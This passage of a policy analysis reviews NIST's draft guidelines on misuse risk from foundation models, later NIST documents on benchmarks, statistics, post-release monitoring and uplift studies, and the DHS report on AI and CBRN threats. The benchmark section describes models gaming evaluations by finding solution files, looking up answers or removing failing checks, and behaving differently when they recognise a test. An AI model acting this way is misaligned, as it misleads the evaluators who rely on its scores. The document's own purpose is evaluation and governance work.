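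If the model helps a lot, the developer should repeat the test with the safeguards on. If success then fell back to 12%, the developer could defend offering the model as a hosted service, where it can monitor and block users. Publishing the weights would be much harder to defend, because people who download them can remove the safeguards, which makes 40% the relevant figure. NIST also warns that a developer has very few ways to withdraw a model once its weights are widely available.

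The result in which the model barely helps does not rule out that the model doubled the success rate, because with 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about minus 7 to plus 11 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, it would run from about minus 1 to plus 5. NIST therefore asks for samples large enough to rule out worrying effects. It also advises looking closely at the best performers, since a few people who gain a great deal may be dangerous even when the average barely changes.

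Estimating harm also takes more than measuring the gain on one task. For rare and severe events, NIST suggests multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood. Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack, and a model raises their success rate on one step from 10% to 40%. On average, four of them then get past that step instead of one. If only one in ten of those who get past it could complete the remaining steps, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.4 a year. The marginal risk is 0.3 attacks a year times the harm from each. That could still be unacceptable if the harm is severe enough, but it is much smaller than the jump from 10% to 40% might suggest.

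For cyber misuse, where the concern is often a larger volume of ordinary attacks, NIST gives a separate calculation. If a model automates a task that takes 20% of an attacker's time, each attack takes 80% as long, and the attacker can make 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. The marginal risk is therefore 25% of the existing harm. NIST adds that the true effect could be smaller, because each new target may be harder to break into, or larger, because easier attacks may attract more attackers.

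The main weakness of the method is its choice of baseline. NIST tells developers to count existing models among the tools that attackers already have. This is reasonable for a single release, but if five models come out in turn and each raises attackers' success rate by another 5 points, the rate could go from 10% to 35% while every developer truthfully reports a small marginal risk. Developers can guard against this by including a group with no AI model in every study and also reporting the gain over that group.

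### What changed after the comments

The institute listed its main changes in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). It had received feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. In response, it:

- added an appendix on ways to measure misuse risk
- added two appendices on particular domains, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse
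- gave more weight to marginal risk
- adapted the guidelines for developers of open models
- wrote new advice for companies and others in the supply chain

The institute thanked the commenters as a group and did not say which complaints led to which changes. Comparing the drafts shows what it conceded, including its largest concession, which its list of changes omits.

In the first draft, NIST asked each developer to decide in advance what level of misuse risk it would consider unacceptable, and to define and record a threshold for every threat profile. NIST made a concession in the second draft, where the developer instead matches capabilities to safeguards and explains why the safeguards are adequate. The developer still has to consider its "risk tolerances", but it no longer has to write down a limit for each threat before it knows the test results.

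Critics of thresholds could have cited NIST itself, which admits in both drafts that performance on one task may not predict performance on another, that the link between test results and real harm is uncertain, and that few methods exist for checking safeguards under realistic conditions. A precise threshold built on such measurements could give false confidence, or lead a company to hold back a harmless model. But a company that has already spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to find its safeguards adequate, and a limit set beforehand would have made that harder. Requiring a rough limit with a stated margin of error would have been a better compromise.

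The change also made NIST's "margin of safety" less useful. In the first draft, this was the gap between the estimated risk and the developer's own risk tolerance, which is a workable rule for deciding on a release. In the second draft, it is the gap between the estimated risk and the real-world risk. Nobody knows the real-world risk at the time of release, so a developer cannot easily tell whether its margin is large enough.

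Open models raised a different problem, because several practices in the first draft assumed that the developer keeps control of its model. The third objective, for example, dealt with "model theft", which makes little sense for a model that anyone may download. The second draft limits that objective to models that need protection. For open models, NIST now suggests that developers set up a way to hear about misuse and work with the platforms that host the weights to counter versions designed for harm. Smaller developers can compare their model with a better-studied one instead of running costly laboratory studies. These changes make the guidelines more usable for developers of open models, but the main difficulty remains that they cannot recall a model once it is published.

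The second draft also follows the life cycle of a model more closely. The first had developers list threats before estimating what the model would be able to do. NIST reversed the order so that developers use the estimate to identify threats, and it added a diagram that places each objective at a stage of the life cycle. The new draft recommends testing during training, after training and once the model is part of a product. A new section advises eight groups besides the original developer, including cloud companies, app stores, academics and members of the public. An app store, for example, can write terms of service that reduce misuse and can report what it finds.

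The two domain appendices are the most practical addition. The chemical and biological appendix divides the work between companies, which understand their models, and government agencies, which know more about attackers. It also proposes stricter access as the potential for harm rises. Basic identity checks might be enough for capabilities with many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse, while more dangerous ones might also require proof that the user belongs to a recognised institution. In the cyber appendix, NIST looks at whether a model lets attackers do more, succeed more often or attempt attacks they previously couldn't. Cyber capabilities are easier to test because evaluators can have a model attack a realistic but isolated computer network without hurting anyone.

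Several smaller edits weakened the guidelines. In the first draft, NIST wanted developers to consider whether to modify, delay or cancel a risky release, but it removed "cancel" from the second. For a model too dangerous to protect, it replaced the option to "not develop the model at all" with delaying development. NIST had also wanted developers to share their practices with independent people who could expose failings publicly. It removed these people from the second draft and stated that the purpose of sharing is to advance the science of AI safety.

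Biden administration officials made all these edits to AI 800-1 before Trump took office. The second draft is more practical than the first and better suited to developers of different sizes, but it gives outsiders less basis for holding a developer accountable.

### What happened to the second draft

NIST updated its announcement on 4 February 2025, two weeks after the revocation, and still invited comments until 15 March.

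By then, EO 14110, one of the three authorities NIST cites in the guidelines' introduction, had been revoked. The administration has since replaced the second, Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 (NSM-25), which had told the institute to write guidance on testing and managing these risks. The third, the National AI Initiative Act, is a statute, which a president cannot revoke, so NIST still has a legal basis for finishing the work. NIST also copied the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model into the glossary, so the text still makes sense without the order.

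The best evidence of the guidelines' status is NIST's own list of publications. The version dated 2 March 2026 has both drafts of AI 800-1 under "Current drafts", almost a year after the comment period closed. NIST evidently does not remove old drafts promptly, since the second draft replaced the first, and the list also includes a 2020 draft on explainable AI that NIST finished in 2021. The listing therefore shows that NIST had not formally withdrawn the guidelines, but not that anyone was working on them. NIST seems not to have issued a final version or withdrawal notice by late 2026, though the March list is the last firm evidence.

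NIST seems to have given no public reason for the delay. The second draft's wording may be a problem, because the draft relies on Biden's order for its scope, recommends the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and suggests that companies align their reports with the voluntary commitments they made to Biden's White House. The subject is less likely to be the obstacle, since Lutnick's task list for the centre covers the same risks. The centre is small and has changed directors often, so it may also have preferred to start again on narrower topics.

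NIST's recent work fits that explanation. In November 2026 it issued a draft on uplift studies, a subject that had taken up several pages of the chemical and biological appendix. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST also plans to update its general guide to handling security incidents and is considering a separate part on misuse and malfunction, which would overlap with the sixth objective of AI 800-1. Neither project would replace all of AI 800-1, and developers would still have no finished federal guideline covering everything from the first forecast to the public report.

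It is unclear how many developers use AI 800-1, but it is easy to document that NIST borrowed from developers. When NIST asked for lists of threat profiles in its first draft, it cited policies that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published.

The second draft contains errors that a final edit would probably have caught. NIST warns that some section numbers in the domain appendices may not match the main text. The draft also places NIST's statutory authority in title 14 of the US Code, which covers the Coast Guard, when the provision is in title 15. Another error affects the substance of an example showing how a developer can clear a new model by comparing it with an older one. In the example, the older model gave "sufficient uplift" on a dangerous task and the new model scores significantly lower. But a model can score lower than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. The argument works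 only if the older model's uplift was too small to matter, so NIST probably meant "insufficient". A developer that followed the example as printed could release a model that it should have held back.

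## What the center has published since the revocation

While AI 800-1 stayed in draft, the center that took it over published four more numbered documents in 2026. All are voluntary and deal mainly with how to measure AI systems.

| Document | Date | Subject | Kind | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | 30 January 2026 | Automated benchmark tests | Recommended practices | Initial public draft; comments closed 31 March 2026 |
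| AI 800-3 | 19 February 2026 | Statistics of benchmark results | Technical report | Published |
| AI 800-4 | March 2026 | Monitoring AI systems after release | Report on workshops and literature | Published |
| SP 2400-801 | 24 November 2026 | Measuring uplift | Recommended practices | Initial public draft; comments open until 22 February 2027 |

The center has finished its reports but left its guidelines in draft, except for ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. NIST issued these in October 2026 with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, ExecutiveGov reported.

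### Benchmark tests, from objectives to results

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators give a model, usually with software scoring the answers. Benchmarks are cheaper and quicker than most other tests, so companies use them to choose products as well as to look for dangers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, AI 800-2 is for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or evaluate AI, though the centre expects people who buy AI systems to benefit too. The centre calls the practices preliminary and says they reflect its own experience of evaluating frontier models with American developers.

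NIST divides the work into three stages, and the first is to set objectives and choose benchmarks. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), evaluators should write down how they will use the results and which ability they want to measure, then record whether each benchmark measures that ability directly or serves as a proxy. NIST considers benchmarks best suited to structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers, and less useful where the work is subjective, keeps changing or involves a person. Most serious misuse involves a person working with the model and correcting it along the way, so benchmarks can only partly measure the risk of misuse.

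*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) covers this stage in more detail. It is a guide for outside evaluators that builds on AI 800-2, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the UK and the European Union. It advises evaluators to read some of the questions themselves, to check that the best models have not "saturated" the benchmark by all scoring too highly to be told apart, and to consider whether the questions were in a model's training data. Keeping questions private reduces that last risk, and in July NIST started a testbed programme that does this.

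In the second stage, evaluators run the tests. They first fix a protocol that covers the prompts, the model's settings and the scoring. NIST wants the protocol to allow fair comparisons between models, resemble real use and keep costs under control. These aims can conflict. For example, a prompt used for every model for the sake of fairness may suit one model badly and hide what it can do. The network's solution is to score all models the same way but let prompts differ when the aim is to find the limit of each model's ability.

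Adjusting prompts creates a risk of its own. Evaluators who keep changing a prompt until the score rises, and then report that score, have partly fitted the prompt to the questions. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests splitting the benchmark into three separate parts:

- two to five questions for a first look at how the model behaves
- 70–80% of the questions for tuning the prompts and settings
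- 20–30% for the final score, which evaluators should not look at until the tuning is over

The split makes the final score less precise. On a 200-question benchmark, a 25% share for the final score is only 50 questions. If the model gets 60% of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 7 for all 200. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the number of questions matters more. For small benchmarks, a smaller tuning share would often be better.

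Models can also get high scores without solving the task, for example by searching for the answers online, finding a solution file left in the test environment or removing the checks they are failing. NIST therefore treats whether to allow internet access during a test as a particularly important decision. The network advises evaluators to keep full logs and read some of them, especially from failed runs. A model may also behave differently because it has recognised the test. Evaluators can report any comments it makes about being tested, but a model that makes no such comments may still be aware of the test.

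The third stage is analysing and reporting results, which evaluators probably neglect most often. NIST recommends publishing a confidence interval or standard error with each score and limiting claims to what the benchmark can support. The network's guide does not cover how to interpret results.

Outsiders' influence on AI 800-2 will be hard to trace because the centre took comments by email and does not plan to publish them. For AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) let commenters use a docket on the government's regulations website instead of email. At least two comments on AI 800-2 are public anyway. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights and civil society groups praised the effort and asked NIST to strengthen and expand it. Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026)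 reports findings on how reliable AI agents are.

NIST does not seem to have issued a final version of AI 800-2. The network was still linking to the initial draft in July, so its guide for ten members is based on a text that NIST may still change. This is some evidence that evaluators will use a federal draft if it is useful. AI 800-2 is also politically easier to adopt than AI 800-1 because it does not depend on Biden's order.

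### Two meanings of accuracy

AI 800-3 covers how to work out the uncertainty in a benchmark score, a problem raised by the third stage of AI 800-2. Evaluators commonly report the share of questions that a model answered correctly. NIST's *New Report*, the center's summary of AI 800-3, explains that this number can estimate either benchmark accuracy, which is the model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, or generalized accuracy, which is its performance across the wider universe of similar questions.

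The two estimates are often almost the same, but their uncertainty differs. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. A model always answers 50 of them correctly, and on each of the other 50 it has a 40% chance of being right at every attempt. Its benchmark accuracy is 70%. An evaluator who does not know this has to estimate it from the model's answers, and faces two sources of variation:

- *Within questions*, the model's answer changes from one attempt to the next. The variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the harder half and zero for the easier half, or 0.12 on average.
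- *Between questions*, some are harder than others. The chance of success is 0.3 above the average for half of them and 0.3 below it for the rest, so the variance is 0.3² = 0.09.

If the evaluator asks each question *k* times, the standard errors are:

- benchmark accuracy: √(0.12 / 100*k*)
- generalized accuracy: √((0.09 + 0.12/*k*) / 100)

Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margins of error.

| Attempts at each question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
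|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±6.8 points | ±9.0 points |
| 10 | ±2.1 points | ±6.3 points |
| 100 | ±0.7 points | ±5.9 points |

More attempts bring the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy close to zero, because the evaluator learns exactly how the model does on those 100 questions. Attempts beyond the first ten barely reduce the uncertainty in generalized accuracy, because the benchmark's writers might have happened to write harder or easier questions. Only a larger set of questions can reduce it much further.

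This affects comparisons between models. Suppose a second model scores 66% after ten attempts at each question, with a similar spread of results but no tendency to miss the same questions as the first. The margin of error on the gap between the two models is about 3 points for benchmark accuracy and about 9 for generalized accuracy. So the 4-point lead is statistically significant on this benchmark, but on similar questions it could easily be due to chance. NIST notes that real pairs of models can differ in this way.

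NIST also tested the generalized linear mixed model, a method common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. It estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On results from 22 frontier models and three well-known benchmarks, it often gave narrower margins of error than simpler methods. However, it requires more assumptions about the data, only some of which evaluators can check.

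The method also showed that chemistry was especially hard for the models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions the models got wrong. A set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. Their answers to any given question were more consistent on the task about simple tables than on the one about logical fallacies, but the table questions varied more in difficulty.

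Consistency matters for misuse because an attacker can often try again. A model that succeeds at a step 40% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. If the attacker can recognise a correct answer, the average score understates the danger.

The statistics do not show that a model that succeeds on questions like those in the benchmark will succeed at a real task. NIST acknowledged in AI 800-1 that the link between test results and real harm is uncertain, and that caveat still applies. Even a precise estimate of generalized accuracy therefore covers only part of what a developer needs to know before release.

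### Monitoring after release

The center published AI 800-4 in March 2026, after the NIST Editorial Review Board approved it in February. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) begins with the limits of testing before release. Testers usually work in controlled conditions, while users bring situations that nobody anticipated, and a model may give different answers to the same question. The report also cites evidence that some models can detect when they are being evaluated.

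They drew on three workshops in April and May 2025, with experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 people from industry and academia. Lutnick did not rename the institute until June, so the project began in the last weeks of the old name. The authors also reviewed 87 papers, having started with 23 and followed their references and suggestions from the workshops. From this material they derived six categories of monitoring:

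- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure
- human factors, including whether the system is transparent to people
- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with regulations and directives
- large-scale impacts, or whether the system promotes "human flourishing"

The last phrase also appears in the policy Trump set in EO 14179. AI 800-1 is entirely about misuse, which is part of one of six categories.

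The rest of the report is mostly about what makes monitoring difficult. Companies share little information about their data, model components and incidents. They struggle to detect drift (a gradual change in how a system performs), to keep logs when a service runs on many machines, and to identify deceptive behaviour. Experts disagree or are unsure about how often to monitor and how much of it to automate. Rao and colleagues report repeated calls for more guidance on methods, from field studies to incident monitoring.

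AI 800-4 is final, but it surveys a problem without explaining how to solve it. A company can use its categories to check for gaps in a monitoring plan, but not to show an auditor that the plan is good enough. AI 800-1 went further, with specific advice on bounties for reporting flaws and protection for outside researchers.

Four of the eight authors had left NIST by the time it published their work, which also supports the press reports of departures from the centre. The outside reviewers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the Partnership on AI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, so civil society groups still had some part in the centre's work even though Lutnick's task list had left them out.

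### The draft on uplift and the new series

SP 2400-801 is the center's draft on how to measure the uplift people get from AI systems. NIST opened it for comment for 90 days, compared with 60 for AI 800-2. NIST may have allowed more time because uplift studies are slower, more expensive and harder to design than benchmarks.

NIST placed AI 800-1 to AI 800-4 in its series on "Trustworthy and Responsible AI", but the new number begins with "SP", for Special Publication, a much older family that includes NIST's general guide to handling computer security incidents. It is unclear what else NIST intends to publish under SP 2400. The change may simply follow from the September order to replace "AI" with "SI", since the name "AI 800-5" would have been awkward after that order. NIST was still giving new drafts AI numbers as late as August. The "801" resembles the old numbering, so the centre's later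 guidelines may also go under SP 2400, but that is a guess.

A separate guide makes sense because a benchmark tests a model on its own, while an uplift study tests people. The International Network left uplift studies out of its own guide and referred evaluators to a paper by RAND, a research organisation. Uplift studies can cover useful work as well as dangerous work. For example, a hospital could use one to test whether a model helps its nurses. This may make the subject attractive to a centre with a mission to promote adoption.

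NIST may rewrite the draft after February, so its recommendations are not settled. Any guidance on uplift still has to address some basic problems of study design, comparison groups and reporting, because they come from the method itself.

Researchers assign participants to groups at random, so that the groups differ on average only in the tools they have. But the result depends on who the participants are. A study of students without laboratory training provides little evidence of whether a model would help a trained biologist, who may gain less on basic steps and more on difficult ones. Participants also need time to learn how to use the model. If they have an afternoon and a determined attacker would have months, the study will probably understate the uplift.

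A model's measured uplift depends on the comparison group. Suppose 10% of people complete a task with no AI, 25% with an older model already on the market, and 30% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over no AI but only 5 points over the older model. A developer that wants to defend a release will prefer the smaller figure. That figure is a fair measure of what the release adds, but it hides the cumulative effect of several releases, so a study should report both figures.

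To have an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 60 people in each group. Detecting the 5-point advantage over the older model takes about 1,250 in each. A developer with 60 people per group would therefore fail to find a significant advantage over the older model about nine times out of ten, even though the advantage is real. Reporting "no significant uplift over existing models" would then be accurate but misleading.

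Keeping the "internet only" group free of AI is also becoming difficult, because ordinary search engines now offer AI-generated answers. Researchers must either block those answers, which gives a clean measure of what AI adds, or allow them, which is closer to what an attacker would do today.

The main safeguard in reporting is preregistration, which means agreeing on the research approach and objectives before collecting data. The network describes it as best practice in AI evaluation. It stops a developer from testing several outcomes and publishing only the reassuring one. A useful report would also give the size of each group, the number of people who dropped out, the margin of error, the model version and which safeguards were on. By the same reasoning as in AI 800-3, adding more people to a study with a single task makes the result for that task more precise but does not show whether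 it holds for other tasks.

Some of this information could help an attacker, especially the details of a task that stands in for weapons work. Developers could publish the design and the size of the gain and give the task itself only to government evaluators, much as AI 800-1 allowed. Other researchers could not then repeat the study, which is a serious drawback but probably an acceptable one for the most dangerous subjects.

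### Which parts of AI 800-1 have successors

The table compares the topics of AI 800-1 with the later documents, going by the scope that NIST gives for each.

| Topic in AI 800-1 | Later document | Taken up again? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a model's abilities and describing likely attackers | None | No |
| Planning safeguards before training | None | No |
| Protecting a model's weights from theft | None | No |
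| Testing what a model can do | AI 800-2 and AI 800-3 | Yes, in more detail and for all abilities, not only dangerous ones |
| Measuring uplift | SP 2400-801 | Yes, in draft |
| Red-teaming safeguards | None | Not yet, though the centre has sought experts in red-teaming |
| Deciding whether to delay or restrict a release | None | No |
| Monitoring for misuse and responding to it | AI 800-4 and the October 2026 practices | Partly; neither is a general guide to misuse after release |
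| Publishing test results, safeguards and reasons for release | AI 800-2 | Partly, for test results only |
| Advice for organisations other than the developer | AI 800-2 | Partly, for those that evaluate or deploy models |

The center has resumed its work on measuring models, but not on the decisions that depend on those measurements. Developers now have much better federal advice than in January 2025 on how to find out that a model is dangerous, but no new advice on whether to release it afterwards.

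There is a reasonable case for working on measurement before release guidance. Tests of dangerous abilities were weak when NIST wrote AI 800-1, and release rules depend on those tests. Measurement is also NIST's traditional expertise, and companies are less likely to resent it as regulation. But the second draft of AI 800-1 no longer contained fixed thresholds, and much of its advice on release, such as checking that safeguards work before relying on them, did not require precise measurement. The need for better methods therefore does not explain why the center stopped giving that advice.

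The center's other projects suggest that its priorities had changed. In February 2026 it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose three aims, according to ExecutiveGov, are industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST also lists an agreement with the General Services Administration to support the evaluation of AI systems that federal agencies may buy. Both projects help people adopt AI with more confidence, rather than hold models back.

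NIST has continued some work on AI's wider effects but has not presented it as the centre's. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a NIST draft, AI 200-2, with a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests of an AI system's real-world impact. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The comment period closed on 6 October. The draft gives no specific advice on dangerous models, but it does treat negative impacts as something to measure.

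There is little sign that the later documents build on AI 800-1. NIST does not mention it when introducing AI 800-2 or AI 800-3, and Rao and colleagues do not name it in their introduction to AI 800-4, though they discuss earlier work on security and risk management. A citation would be most natural in SP 2400-801, but it is unclear whether there is one. NIST has not described any of the new documents as a replacement for AI 800-1. A developer that based its testing on AI 800-1 can update its testing policy from the newer drafts, but the January 2025 draft of AI 800-1 is still the center's most recent general advice on threat profiles, protecting weights and release decisions.

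## The Homeland Security report on AI and CBRN threats

In EO 14110, Biden gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to produce CBRN threats and how AI could help to counter them, and to report to him. He also wanted advice on regulating or overseeing the models concerned. DHS finished its report in April 2024 and published it in June. Unlike AI 800-1, NIST's guidelines for developers, the report is final, but the office that wrote it no longer exists.

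### The office and its sources

Staff in DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) wrote the report. Congress created the office in a December 2018 law (available on govinfo) and moved the staff and budget of the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office into it. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* puts its size at just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors. The office mainly gave detection equipment and training to local police, the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and other agencies.

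Mary Ellen Callahan, a former privacy and cybersecurity lawyer at Disney, led the office. In a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), she said her staff had spoken to every major developer of large language models, as well as foreign allies, trade associations, think tanks and academics. They then asked other agencies several times to comment on their findings. The AI Safety Institute took part, and MeriTalk lists the Department of Energy and outside evaluators among the other contributors.

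Callahan described many conversations but no experiments, so the office's view of what AI could do seems to rest on expert judgement, some of it from the companies whose models were in question. That was a reasonable way to meet a 180-day deadline, but it makes the findings harder to check than measured results.

### How far AI had lowered the barriers

The office's main finding was that AI lowers the barriers to CBRN misuse. Early coverage made the danger sound more immediate than Callahan did. Barr (2024) wrote in the ABC News article *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors* that AI would make it easier to "conceptualize and conduct" attacks. Two months later, Callahan told the podcast that "AI has not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier". The two statements are compatible if the finding is a forecast. Callahan wanted standards in place before the risk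 grew, rather than in five years.

The forecast was most definite about access to knowledge. According to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the office warned that public AI tools could give malicious people easier access to information on developing and delivering chemical and biological weapons. Laboratory access was still a hurdle, but the office worried about "cloud labs", which run experiments remotely for customers and might let some of them stay anonymous.

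Callahan made the same distinction in GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, saying that physically making these weapons remained hard and that many steps lay between an idea and its execution. She wanted guidance that gave the authorities a chance to stop an attacker at several of those steps. The separate federal framework for screening synthetic DNA orders follows the same logic.

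The office also found problems in some chemical and biological AI models, including high failure rates, invented results and doubtful data, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024). It expected further development to make the models more accurate, but AI experts suggested some of the errors might be harder to fix. The forecast of growing danger depends partly on who was right. DHS does not seem to have published a newer assessment, so its public view is still based on the models of early 2024.

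The office was more confident about the weaknesses in the law, judging that gaps in chemical and biological security rules, combined with greater use of AI, could make dangerous research more likely, whether deliberate or accidental. It also saw defensive uses for AI, such as tracing an attack to its source, screening cargo, monitoring compliance with weapons agreements and watching for disease outbreaks.

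Axios reported that the office thought open models made it easier for bad actors to engineer pathogens. But Callahan told GZERO Media that open models were not the report's focus, and that she cared more about the data that went into a model than about whether anyone could download it. A practical weakness of her view is that developers cannot recall published weights.

### What stayed out of public view

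DHS released a fact sheet and selected excerpts at the end of April 2024. It released the full 24-page report on 21 June, after what FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* calls "apparent suggestions from presidential advisers". Press accounts mention neither a classified annex nor cuts to the April text, though either is possible.

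The government did withhold a separate report. Callahan said the Department of Energy, which has the expertise on radiological and nuclear threats, was writing a classified assessment of them, so her office concentrated on chemical and biological threats despite the "CBRN" in its report's title. She said it also chose this focus because AI was more advanced in those fields and some models had already absorbed public information about them. The public report's limited coverage of nuclear risk is therefore not evidence that officials thought the risk was small.

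### Advice to agencies and developers

Although Biden had invited recommendations on regulation, the office did not start by asking for new powers. Callahan told GZERO Media that export controls, intellectual property law and technology transfer rules already gave the government a good deal to work with. She would have liked to add the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, but that programme was no longer in force. The office listed the lack of an "overarching legal or regulatory framework" for AI research among the main challenges, so it seems to have relied on voluntary steps more for reasons of speed and politics than because it considered the law adequate.

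She based her case for common standards on the history of online advertising. In the early 2000s, she recalled, companies signed up to broad voluntary rules and each applied them differently. This led to a race to the bottom, in which a company could claim to comply without doing so. She saw the same danger in the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. Some developers had hired chemists and biologists to look for dangerous capabilities, while others relied on their usual safety staff.

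Callahan said the office's report advised against having the government red-team private models, and favoured giving developers baseline benchmarks and guidelines to do it themselves. However, government evaluators now test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, while the most relevant guidelines, including AI 800-1's appendix on chemical and biological misuse, are still drafts.

FedScoop, MeriTalk and Nextgov describe the recommendations in some detail:

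- Developers should protect model weights from theft, test their models internally and with outside red teams, and check who is using high-risk tools, such as software for designing biological molecules.
- Biological laboratories should consider making one official responsible for the point at which digital designs become physical materials.
- Agencies should agree on how to classify information about AI and CBRN threats, increase oversight of remote laboratories, and offer threat training to evaluators who pass background checks.
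- Agencies should also write criteria for protecting sensitive data, or keeping it out of public databases on which AI models could train.

The office also proposed a "safe harbour" for people who report a hazard, including one they created by accident. Callahan thought protecting them from prosecution might require regulation. The other recommendations were voluntary and needed no new rules.

### After the revocation

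It is unclear whether DHS still has the report on its main website or has moved it to an archive. The department does not seem to have updated the report or announced its withdrawal. Because the report set no requirements, DHS had little reason to withdraw it.

The recommendations are easier to trace, although the record is incomplete. In July 2024 Callahan's office was still working on an implementation plan, which it does not seem to have published. Other bodies took up some of the same subjects. Late that year, for example, the AI Safety Institute asked for advice on the responsible development of chemical and biological models. *RFI Response* (Batalis and Venkatram, 2024) was CSET's reply. The institute had taken part in the DHS discussions, and Callahan had named it as the best way to reach developers, but this is weak evidence that the DHS report prompted the request.

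| Recommendation of 2024 | Later developments |
|---|---|
| Test questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses" | NIST's centre tests models, but no federal thresholds appear to be public |
| A standard framework for testing before release and reporting hazards afterwards | Voluntary testing agreements with five developers; no standard framework |
| Protection of model weights | Advice in AI 800-1, still a draft |
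| Criteria for protecting sensitive data | No public criteria apparent; a related check of government datasets lost its mandate with EO 14110 |
| Safe harbour for people who report hazards | Advice to developers in AI 800-1; no federal protection apparent |
| AI risks in the national biodefence plan and three national security memoranda | Trump ordered a review of Biden's security memoranda; result for this proposal unclear |
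| Sharing of threat information, partly through DHS's AI Safety and Security Board | DHS terminated the board |

The proposal for thresholds came closest to succeeding. NIST included such limits in the first draft of AI 800-1 but dropped them from the second.

### How Congress broke up the office

CWMD's legal authority was due to expire on 21 December 2023, more than a year before Trump's return, and according to *Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Shutdown Impacts* (2026), only funding bills extended it after that. Talking Points Memo attributes the failure to renew it to procedural manoeuvres by Senator Rand Paul. Callahan's staff worked on the AI report under the threat of closure, and she later presented the report as proof of the office's value.

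After Trump's inauguration, Talking Points Memo reported that DOGE, the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, was about to close the office. Callahan, who had left it in 2025, argued against closure in The Hill's *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, giving the example of drones spraying a chemical agent over a stadium. The office survived that year. The Department of Homeland Security's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* counts 1,020 operations, engagements, trainings and exercises, but none of the programmes it describes deals with AI risk. This suggests that the subject was not a priority, although a promotional summary can leave things out.

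According to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026), the administration proposed eliminating the office in its fiscal year 2026 budget request, and Congress dismantled it in that year's appropriations act, which became law on 30 April 2026. The table shows the total funding that went to each organization that took over the office's work.

| New home within DHS | Main functions received | 2026 funding |
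|---|---|---|
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | Operational support, training, grants to cities, biological detection support | $217 million |
| Office of the Secretary | CBRN risk and detection planning; National Biosurveillance Integration Center | $57 million |
| Science and Technology Directorate | Research, forensics and development of detectors | $54 million |
| Customs and Border Protection | Radiation portals and other detectors | $42 million |
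| Coast Guard, Transportation Security Administration and Secret Service | Portable detectors | $4 million |

No item in this list mentions AI. The CBRN risk staff now in the Secretary's office seem most likely to take over the report, but they may move again. The administration's request for 2027, submitted shortly before the act passed, would put the strategy, risk and intelligence work in a new office inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

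In *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, a post on a specialist chemical security blog, Coyle (2026) considers some of the transfers sensible, such as giving radiation portals to the border agency that uses them. He objects that a civil-service coordinator has replaced an assistant secretary, which he expects to reduce the subject's influence within the department. He also points out that Congress needs to rewrite the section of the US Code on the office to match the new arrangement.

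The revocation of EO 14110 did not cause the office to close. The office had an expiry date and few defenders in the administration, and it would probably have closed even if it had never written about AI. But the closure affects the report more than the revocation did, because nobody now has an obvious duty to update it.

### The AI Safety and Security Board

Biden had also told DHS to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure. The CWMD report named the board as a way to share information and establish good practice. On the day Trump revoked EO 14110, acting DHS secretary Benjamine Huffman ended the membership of everyone on the department's advisory committees. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he cited the "misuse of resources" and a wish to put national security first.

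This emptied the committees without abolishing them. In a 29 January letter published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025), a senator accepted that presidents may choose their own advisers but criticised the department for having no replacements ready. The senator urged Kristi Noem, the new secretary, to reinstate the members or appoint others quickly.

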